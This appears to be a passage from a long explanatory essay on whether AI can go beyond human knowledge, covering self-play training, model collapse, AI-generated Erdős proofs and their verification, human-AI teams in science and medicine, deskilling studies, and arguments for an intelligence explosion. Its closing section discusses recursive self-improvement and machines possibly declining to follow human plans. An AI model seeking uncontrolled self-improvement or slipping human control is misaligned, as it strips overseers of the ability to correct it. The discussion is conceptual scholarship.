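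R1-Zero needed people to supply the problems. *Absolute Zero*, a paper by Andrew Zhao and colleagues from May 2025, removes this need by having a model set programming puzzles for itself. In one type, the model predicts what a short program will do with a given input, and the computer finds the right answer by running the program. The model's reward for setting a puzzle is 1 − s, where s is the share of its own attempts that succeed, or 0 if they all fail. The reward is 0.75 for a puzzle it solves in two attempts out of eight, and 0 for one it always solves. This pushes the model towards puzzles that it can solve, but only rarely.

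The resulting model did slightly better on average across programming and mathematics tests than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems that people had chosen. But "zero" describes only this last stage of training, because Zhao and colleagues started from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code.

| System | Examples | Rules or checker | Reward | Problems |
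|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games | From people | Winning | The game |
| AlphaGo Zero | None | From people | Winning | The game |
| MuZero | None | Mostly learned | Winning | The game |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Human text, but no worked solutions in the second stage | From people | Right answers | From people |
| Absolute Zero | Human text, but no worked solutions in the second stage | From people | Right answers and well-judged puzzles | From the model |

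### Whether this training adds ability

If reinforcement learning only brings out what a base model could already do, then the ability still comes from human text. Yang Yue and colleagues argued for that premise in 2025 using a measure called pass@k. The model gets k attempts at each problem, and the problem counts as solved if any attempt is right. If each attempt is right with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

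Suppose a test has two problems, one fairly easy for the model and one hard:

| | Easy problem, chance per attempt | Hard problem, chance per attempt | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has nearly tripled the score for a single attempt. But with a hundred attempts the base model would probably solve both problems, while the trained model can no longer solve the second. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with dozens or hundreds. Andrew Zhao, who helped write an ambitious case for such training, was also an author of this paper, which is the best-known criticism of it.

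Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen model with random rewards. Its score on a set of competition mathematics problems still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when the rewards were correct. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something already in the model. They did little for models from other companies, which is a reason not to generalise from Qwen alone.

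Other researchers disputed Yue's conclusion. Xumeng Wen and colleagues pointed out that a base model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right number by bad reasoning. When they counted only attempts with correct reasoning as well, the trained models stayed ahead however many attempts each model had, although the researchers relied on another AI to judge the reasoning. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual, on a wider variety of tasks. They found some puzzles that the trained model usually solved but the base model failed at every attempt.

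Lifan Yuan and colleagues tested this question more cleanly by inventing text operations with meaningless names, so the model couldn't have encountered them before. The model first learned each operation separately. Reinforcement learning on pairs of operations then enabled it to carry out longer chains than it had practised, whereas training it to copy correct solutions did not.

The phrase "already in the base model" also means less than it seems to. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, including a correct proof of any theorem that has one. If the model gets each step of a 30-step proof right half the time, it will complete the proof about once in a billion attempts. If training raises its reliability to 95 per cent per step, it will succeed about once in five. Nobody could have used the ability before that training, even if the training only brought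 it out.

This defence is about ability, though, and Yue's argument still has force on the question of where that ability comes from. The individual steps probably came from human writing, even if no person ever put them together in that order.

### Learning from the world or from copies

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want machines to depend much less on human writing. In their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", they argue that a machine trained to imitate human reasoning inherits the mistakes in it. A model trained on the thought of a thousand years ago might have explained the world in religious terms, and a model trained on the thought of three hundred years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. To get further, they say, either model would have to make predictions, do experiments and observe the results.

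They therefore propose agents that learn from acting in the world over long periods, with rewards based on measurements such as a person's heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels in the air. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated 100 million more with the help of a proof checker.

AlphaProof supports their view less than it seems to, because a proof checker gives quick, unambiguous feedback, while an agent that learns from exam results may have to wait a year for each one. People would also still set these agents' aims by choosing which measurements count as success, even though the agents' abilities would not originate in human knowledge.

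Text from other models is a cheaper substitute for human text, but training on it can make a model's output much worse. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church building produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this degradation model collapse.

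When each generation of a model learns from the previous one's output, rare things disappear first. Suppose one sentence in a hundred of that output mentions a certain bird, and the next generation learns from a hundred sentences drawn at random. The chance that none of them mentions the bird is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If none does, that generation and all later ones have no way to learn about the bird.

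Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that this result depends on throwing away the earlier data. In a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's data replaces the earlier data, but never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first generation if the new data is added to the old. Shumailov and colleagues had already found that keeping a tenth of the original text greatly reduced the damage.

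AlphaGo Zero learned only from its own games and kept improving, because it could use the rules of Go to determine which moves had led to a win. Training on its own output harms a system mainly when nothing outside the system corrects that output. A language model that learns from its own answers needs either a reliable way to check them or a continuing supply of human writing.

### Answers that nobody had written down

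If a problem really is open, a model cannot have copied its solution. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems from the list left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about these problems, replied that GPT-5 had found published solutions he hadn't known about. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, but people had worked out all the solutions.

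Bloom later helped build a stricter test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), which uses 68 of the most interesting and difficult of the 652 problems still open in August. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with no human help, no internet access and a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It can consult 476,000 mathematics papers, but access to those papers had made no difference in a similar test, perhaps because models had already learned what they needed in training.

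Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. With repeated attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000. These scores may understate what the models can do in ordinary mathematical language. Translating an 18-page solution to an earlier Erdős problem into Lean took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the solution relied on a deep result that nobody had yet translated.

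By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed solutions to 17 of the 68, many from the collection OpenAI had published earlier that month. OpenAI didn't work under the test's limits, so the 17 can't be compared directly with Astra's two.

The collection contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its agents about 4,000 problems, so they produced results on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI hasn't said which problems the agents got no results on. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent.

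The checking is far from complete. At release, 127 of the 372 had proofs in Lean. Four days later, Leech and colleagues reported that 42 per cent did, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the same figure in late November. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew the three because one had a wrong sign and the other two depended on it. OpenAI had repaired fourteen more by 10 October. Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of those without Lean proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

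Leech and colleagues added that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements in Lean matched the original problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a related difficulty with OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's.

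Human mathematics also contains mistakes. When the company Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups into Lean, it reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. A few corrections among 722 manuscripts therefore do not justify dismissing the collection. Even if only the results with Lean proofs turn out to be correct, the model will have gone beyond known human mathematics well over a hundred times.

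The model still depends on that record. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, announced ten earlier results by Astra. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, mathematicians who had read the full paper said that two of the most exciting results relied on recent human work without properly citing it. One improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of a thousand or more dimensions, using an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator. The other settled a long-standing question about groups, which are systems of mathematical objects, by combining ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards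 expected of human mathematicians, and promised small updates to the paper.

This fits the view of Farrell and colleagues that large models recombine what people already know. But many human proofs also recombine known ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that even a famously hard problem may be solved by a small change to a known method, and that experts can take a long time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

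People may also have supplied fewer of the problems than it appears. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. The mathematicians suspect the model posed them. OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model did some of the problem formulation that Logan considers beyond AI.

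After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned in an open letter that using open problems to test models could close off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. The August results give AI companies their own reason to worry about this. If Astra needed Miller's 2016 argument, a future model may need ideas that mathematicians have not yet published, and mathematicians will publish fewer of them if they give up.

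In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more hopeful about what people could gain from the October collection. He has no doubt that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with its ideas once they understood them.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess players have already begun to learn from a machine in this way. AlphaZero had no human games to imitate, but Thomas McGrath and colleagues found in 2022 that its network had learned to represent many concepts that human players use, such as king safety. Any good learner would evidently discover some of what people know about chess, so that knowledge is not merely a human tradition.

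In a study published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for the opposite, concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They compared positions from the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with positions from lines it rejected. They then looked for a pattern v in the network's internal numbers z that was stronger in the preferred line:

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

Among the patterns that satisfied this, they favoured those that used as few of the numbers as possible. They discarded any that human games explained as well as AlphaZero's own games did. A pattern that couldn't be taught to another program was unlikely to be much use to a person, so they also trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each remaining pattern. They kept the pattern only if this version then played better in new positions of the same kind.

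Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, and tried a second set of positions. All four did better on the second set. This suggests, but does not prove, that they had learned the concepts, because with four players and no comparison group, some of the gain may have come from practice with that type of puzzle.

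The researchers never put the concepts into words, so the grandmasters had to work out from positions and moves alone why a move that looked unnatural was good. They could do this because they already knew a great deal about chess. A beginner would have learned little from the same positions, and mathematicians may likewise learn little from a machine-generated proof that runs to thousands of pages.

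Go provides evidence on a larger scale. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. Move quality had hardly changed for decades, but it rose after programs overtook people in 2016, and players also began to try more new moves. The programs extended human skill, even though the strongest of them had learned Go without seeing a human game.

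## Whether people and AI together do better than AI alone

Go professionals have learned a great deal from programs, but can they still improve a program's play? Braga and Logan predicted in 2017 that AI guided by people will always be more productive than an AGI working alone. Their claims about selves and purposes are hard to test, but this prediction can be checked against results.

Whether the prediction is substantial depends on what counts as guidance. If choosing the task is enough, the prediction is nearly trivial, because somebody has to start the machine. It is substantial only if guidance also means helping with the work or checking it, as people did in the case that Braga and Logan later offered as evidence.

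### The signal that software half missed

On 17 August 2017, gravitational waves from two merging neutron stars reached the two LIGO detectors, in Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana, and the European detector Virgo. The software registered the signal only at Hanford, and Logan and Braga believe the team would have had to dismiss it as a fault if Reed Essick had not searched the Livingston data. They conclude that AI "combined with human intervention produces the most desirable results".

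LIGO's own accounts give the software more credit. *GW170817*, the discovery paper (Abbott, 2017), reports that an automated search identified the merger from the Hanford data. The search didn't register the signal at Livingston because a burst of noise had overloaded part of the electronics there for less than 5 milliseconds, about a second before the stars merged. Virgo's data arrived late. People then saw the signal clearly in plots of the data from both LIGO sites, and an automated search confirmed it after the team had cut out the noise.

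The Hanford alert was already very strong. Cannon (2017), in *Back story of GW170817 and Electromagnetic Follow-up Observations*, recalls that it reached his phone nine minutes after the event and gave a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000 years. A NASA satellite had also recorded a burst of gamma rays within two seconds of the merger. Some people briefly doubted the signal because Livingston had reported nothing, but it is hard to believe they would have discarded it. LIGO was still lucky that one of the six automated searches running that day found the signal, because the other five had missed it.

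*LIGO Detection of Colliding Neutron Stars Spawns Global Effort* (Burtnyk, 2017) describes how Essick wondered why the Livingston detector hadn't reported anything, ran an algorithm that looks for bursts of noise, and found one at the right moment. He then searched the files by hand and found the merger. This mattered mainly because astronomers needed data from more than one detector to know where to point their telescopes. With data from all three detectors, they narrowed the source to 31 square degrees of sky, and within 12 hours they had photographed the fireball.

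Cannon, who worked on the search that raised the alert, says the noise made it miss the signal at Livingston because of a known bug that the team had chosen not to fix. The next version of the code already contained the fix. Dal Canton, Nitz and colleagues later ran an improved version of another search on the same data (*Realtime search for compact binary mergers*, 2020). It detected the merger from Hanford data alone, well past the threshold for a public alert. By default it still rejected the Livingston data because of a warning flag, but it found the signal at both sites when the researchers set it to ignore such flags.

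Logan and Braga call this software AI, but it works by comparing the data with a library of signals physicists calculated in advance. Its failure at Livingston is therefore weak evidence of what an AGI would miss. People also remember cases where someone corrected a machine, and are less likely to hear about cases where someone overruled a machine that was right. Researchers have to count both to find out whether people help on balance.

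### Chess teams

Chess provided the first famous evidence that people and computers make good teams. In 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult a program. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this time they drew 3–3. Kasparov thought the programs had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers, beating grandmasters who also had computers. In his 2010 essay "The Chess Master and the Computer", Kasparov argued that a good method of working with the machines had mattered more than the strength of the players or the machines. Writers on business and technology have cited the result ever since as proof that people will continue to have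 a role alongside AI.

Chess programs have since become much stronger, and the advantage of adding a person has shrunk until it is hard to detect. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think about a move and may consult programs, nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. People may still contribute something that these results don't show, because chess may be a draw when both sides play very well, which would leave a better team little chance to win.

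The amateurs of 2005 were useful because their programs had weaknesses that a person could learn to recognise. The Go program KataGo still had at least one such weakness. It misjudged rings of stones, and an amateur who knew this could have caught the error. A person can therefore make a real contribution that the next version of the program makes unnecessary, as a bug fix at LIGO removed one of the reasons for Essick's search.

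### How a team can beat the person and lose to the machine

Suppose an AI judges whether 100 hotel reviews are genuine or fake, and gets 73 right. A person who sees its verdicts overrules 20 of them. Eight of these changes correct a mistake and 12 make a right answer wrong, so the team gets 73 + 8 − 12 = 69 right. If the person would have got 55 right alone, the team does better than the person alone by 14 reviews but worse than the AI alone by 4.

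When a task has two possible answers, overruling the AI raises the score only if the person is right in more than half of their disagreements with it. Someone who is worse at the task overall will often be worse at recognizing when the AI is wrong.

The number of changes is invented, but the three totals come from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, compare it with another task from the same research, in which people identified birds in photographs:

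| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate at both tasks, but people were better than the AI at identifying birds, and apparently also good at judging when to trust it.

Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences by Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. Teams beat people working alone by 0.64, a fairly large difference, but did worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.23, which is small but statistically reliable. Teams scored 0.46 higher than the person alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 lower than the AI alone when the AI was better.

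The type of task also mattered. Combining people and AI reduced performance when the task was to choose among fixed options. It seemed to improve performance when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, but this gain was too uncertain to establish that it was real. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive but equally uncertain.

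These figures contradict the word "always" in Braga and Logan's prediction. They also contradict some later writing about medicine. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, a 2026 review, cites research concluding that doctors and AI working together outperform either working alone. That is true of some tasks, but it was not true on average in these experiments.

However, outperforming the better of its members is a demanding standard for a team. A hospital has to choose before it knows whether the doctor or the AI will do better, so a team may be a sensible precaution even if it rarely outperforms both.

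In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues argue that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers that had reported the experiments. Participants typically had one session of about 30 cases and no practice, and only ten of the papers included feedback on whether answers were right. Teams with feedback tended to do slightly better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, and teams without it slightly worse, but neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero.

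The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its advice. With explanations but no feedback, teams did clearly worse than their better member (g = −0.31). With both, they seemed to do better (g = 0.3, though the margin of error includes zero). This makes sense, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer will mislead people until they learn that such explanations can be wrong. But none of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so Berger and colleagues can't be sure that feedback caused the difference. Feedback is also slow or absent in many jobs. A doctor who sends a patient home, for example, may never learn whether the diagnosis was right.

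### Doctors with and without a language model

The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected mostly used older, specialised AI. The best-known test with a language model is a randomised trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, fifty American doctors each had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and a random half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which doctors had GPT-4 scored the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis.

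The doctors' typical score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 92 per cent on the same cases, much better than the doctors who had access to it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, notes that the trial didn't measure why those doctors did worse. They may have written poor prompts, or stuck to their first impressions when GPT-4 disagreed.

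Two later trials found that AI helped doctors more. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues gave doctors a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on the diagnosis, and compared two ways of using it against normal reference sources. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5's suggestions to doctors diagnosing kidney disease. A doctor's answer counted as correct if the right disease was among the top three.

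| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The AI alone did best in every row, but the rows can't be compared with one another because the trials used different cases and scoring.

Bentegeac and colleagues also recorded what the doctors thought before they saw the suggestion, which helps to explain the result. In 178 answers the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, but the doctor adopted the right diagnosis in only 85. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong because of a wrong suggestion. The doctors in this trial lost far more by trusting GPT-5 too little than by trusting it too much, which is the usual worry about AI in medicine. Doctors treating real patients in a clinic might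 behave differently.

How the AI presents its advice may also affect how well the team does. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) found that the format of GPT-4's explanations affected how accurately doctors read medical images. Better presentation could narrow the gap between the team and the AI. The team could even outperform the AI, but only if doctors can recognise the cases the AI gets wrong.

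The label "AI alone" is misleading in these trials because people had already done part of the work. Someone had examined the patients, ordered tests and written up the findings that seemed relevant. In Goh's trial, the researchers had also worked out a good prompt for GPT-4. A model that makes the best use of a clear summary may do much worse with a frightened patient who forgets to mention a medicine. Goh and colleagues warn against reading their result as support for diagnosis without a doctor.

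Diagnosis may also be an unusually favourable task for AI. In another randomised trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to treat patients rather than diagnosing them. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) reports that GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points, but they took about two minutes longer over each case. The extra time matters to a prediction about productivity, because an AI working alone could be slightly less accurate than a team and still be more productive if each case no longer took ten minutes of a doctor's time.

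In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, radiologists and AI did different jobs. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) used AI to sort the scans of about 53,000 women by risk. One radiologist read most scans, and two read those with the highest risk. A similar number of women had standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and reduced the radiologists' reading by 44 per cent. This is strong evidence that people and AI together do better than people alone, but it doesn't test Braga and Logan's prediction, because no group of women had their scans read only by AI.

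### Research that takes days

A diagnosis takes minutes, but a research project involves choosing a question, working on it for days or months, and judging the result. People could become unnecessary for one of these steps and remain essential for another.

Kirgis and colleagues tested the last two in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but they didn't judge their own work well enough, and the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A check on one of the questions with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result.

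Two projects are a very small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their question. But the result is consistent with what happened in mathematics. Most of OpenAI's October results came from one agent with one prompt, and Lean could check many of the proofs. No similar program can check whether a machine learning experiment was a fair test of an interesting idea.

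In *Research acceleration*, a statement from September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have built an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities". OpenAI's own figures suggest that people also help with execution. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention.

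A reader who sees only the success rate could easily credit the system with work it did not finish alone. But a substantial share of the successes needed no intervention, and for those tasks a person standing by would have added cost without improving the outcome. The figures come from OpenAI, which has an interest in making its system appear capable.

A dispute over an enzyme shows how hard it can be to separate human and AI contributions. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen then told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both statements could be true, since Anthropic said only that Claude had helped. If the group is right, people had found the subject and gathered at least some of the evidence, though Claude might still have noticed something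 they had missed.

To settle the matter, one would have to compare what the group told Claude with what Claude then proposed. Even that would not show whether Claude would have done better or worse alone, because nobody ran the project without the Copenhagen findings.

Logan considers choosing questions the most distinctively human part of research, and these cases provide the least evidence about it because people made those choices. Kirgis and colleagues supplied the questions, and OpenAI's staff set the priorities. Researchers could test Logan's view by letting agents choose half of a laboratory's projects and people choose the other half, and asking outside experts several years later which half had proved more valuable. The projects people chose might well prove more valuable, but a laboratory can't find out without letting agents choose some.

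### What happens to the user's own skill

How well a person and an AI work together over time also depends on which skills the person keeps. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. During mathematics practice, some pupils used an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. Others used a version that gave hints, drew on material from teachers and avoided revealing the answer. A third group had only their textbooks and notes.

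Pupils with the ordinary version scored 48 per cent higher in practice than those without AI, but 17 per cent lower in a later exam where no one could use AI. Pupils with the version that gave hints scored 127 per cent higher in practice and about the same in the exam. Those with the ordinary version had often asked it for the answer, and they did not realise that they had learned less.

So the harm came from a particular way of using AI, and other designs can improve learning. In a 2025 study of 194 physics students at Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues found that students learned more in less time from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class with a teacher. That tutor, too, guided students through the problem instead of solving it for them.

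Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar split among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study from Anthropic. They had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant were not reliably faster, and they averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without it. Users who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who let it write the code. But the users chose how to work, so some of this difference may be due to existing differences between them.

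Pupils and programmers who are learning may fail to gain a skill. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied whether 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland lost some of a skill they already had after the centres began using AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen. The skill was finding adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The researchers examined only colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before AI arrived, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards.

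The study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use AI, and the periods differed in other ways, so AI may not have caused the fall. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients in the second period, a smaller share than they had found without it in the first. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the workload may have affected every examination. If AI did cause the fall, a few months were enough to make experienced doctors noticeably worse. That possibility is a good reason to run a randomised trial, but this study is weak evidence of how much skill the doctors lost.

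### Testing Otto without his notebook

A defender of the extended mind could object to all these tests. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, asking him for the museum's address without it tests a damaged mind, and a low score is to be expected. On this view, a person whose unaided performance falls may be no less able, because some of the ability has moved into the tool, and a fair test would let the person use it.

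This reply is reasonable for many skills, such as working out square roots by hand, which few people mind having lost. But it works only if people can do with the aid what they used to do without it. On this account, an endoscopist who misses growths without AI has lost nothing if the AI finds them and is always available. In the Polish centres it wasn't always available, since doctors did 648 examinations without it after it was introduced. By Clark and Chalmers' condition of constant availability, it was therefore a poor candidate for being part of the doctors' minds.

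The reply also fits the Turkish pupils badly. They were practising to understand mathematics, and the ordinary version of GPT-4 got their problems wrong about half the time. Pupils who couldn't solve the problems couldn't tell when it was wrong. Otto only has to be able to read to use his notebook, whereas a person who works with a fallible AI has to know enough to catch its mistakes. If using the AI erodes that knowledge, the person gradually loses the ability that made the team better than the AI alone.

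## Whether AI can improve itself into a singularity

If AI working alone became better at designing AI than any team with people in it, each system could build a better successor without waiting for people. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, described where this might lead.

### The argument in steps

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

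1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore design better machines than people can.
3. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it could design a better machine than itself.
4. That machine could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He expected such a machine by 2000. He also guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which now seems more accurate than his date.

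Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned this into an argument whose premises an opponent can attack one at a time:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is, there will soon afterwards be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If there is, there will soon afterwards be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.
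4. So there will be AI of this last kind before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon afterwards" within decades. Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing, such as a war, a ban or a loss of interest, stops a system from using an ability it has. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so the argument could succeed even if Braga and Logan were right that no machine has a self or feels anything, as long as this didn't limit what machines can do.

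For the first premise, Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. The second premise requires a method that engineers can extend. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Copying a brain has a similar drawback, since improving the copy only makes it more faithful to the original. Machine learning looks more promising because engineers can improve the algorithm or train for longer.

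The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one that built it, the machine 49 generations after the first is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

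Chalmers finds the thesis plausible partly because small differences in ability seem to lead to large differences in what people design. His example is Turing, who helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. One example is weak evidence for a law about all intelligent systems, and Turing also had an education and colleagues that most people lacked.

Chalmers thinks that motives are the most likely obstacle to a singularity. People may decide not to build the machines that would lead to one, or those machines may decide not to build their successors. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they didn't expect the American government to prevent such research, because a foreign power might then build the machines first.

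### Thinking faster

Machines could also undergo an explosion in speed, which is separate from intelligence. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, imagined machines that double the speed of computers in every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two years, but the machines then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that six months. The total time never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are. The laws of physics would eventually stop the process, though possibly at speeds far beyond any brain's.

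The computer scientist Toby Walsh made six arguments about the singularity and concluded that it was possible but unlikely. One was that a dog that thought much faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Roman Yampolskiy examined all six in "The Singularity May Be Near", his article for the special issue of *Information*, and reached similar conclusions, except that he thought a singularity more likely than Walsh did.

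Walsh is right that thinking faster doesn't give a system an ability it lacks. But a competent researcher who thought a thousand times faster would do forty years of work in about two weeks, unless the work involved waiting.

### Four kinds of growth

Pei Wang and his colleagues accept that machines can reach human-level intelligence and still reject the singularity. In *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, they write S for a system's overall score at solving problems and S′ for the rate at which that score is rising. This gives them four kinds of system:

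| Kind of growth | Score, S | Rate of learning, S′ | Their examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Stays the same | Zero | Traditional programs |
| Bounded | Rises towards a ceiling | Positive, but falls towards zero | Most machine learning algorithms |
| Steady | Rises without limit | Positive and constant | Many AGI projects, including NARS |
| Exponential | Rises exponentially | Rises exponentially | None that they think anyone could build |

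They identify intelligence with S′ rather than S. An IQ test seems to measure S, but the original quotient was closer to a rate because it divided a person's "mental age" by their actual age.

By this definition, a steady system never becomes more intelligent, even after its score passes everyone else's. Wang and colleagues can therefore expect machines to outscore people overall and still deny that there will be superintelligence. If the singularity only means AI exceeding human intelligence, as Logan and Braga define it, whether it will happen depends on whether one measures S or S′.

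A system's intelligence could grow exponentially only if the system kept improving the way it learns. Wang and colleagues consider this unrealistic because trying out new designs takes enormous resources and a bad change could be disastrous. They also deny that a program gains anything fundamental from rewriting its own code, which programs in languages such as Lisp have long been able to do. They suspect that no way of learning is much better than the human one, but they call this a hypothesis.

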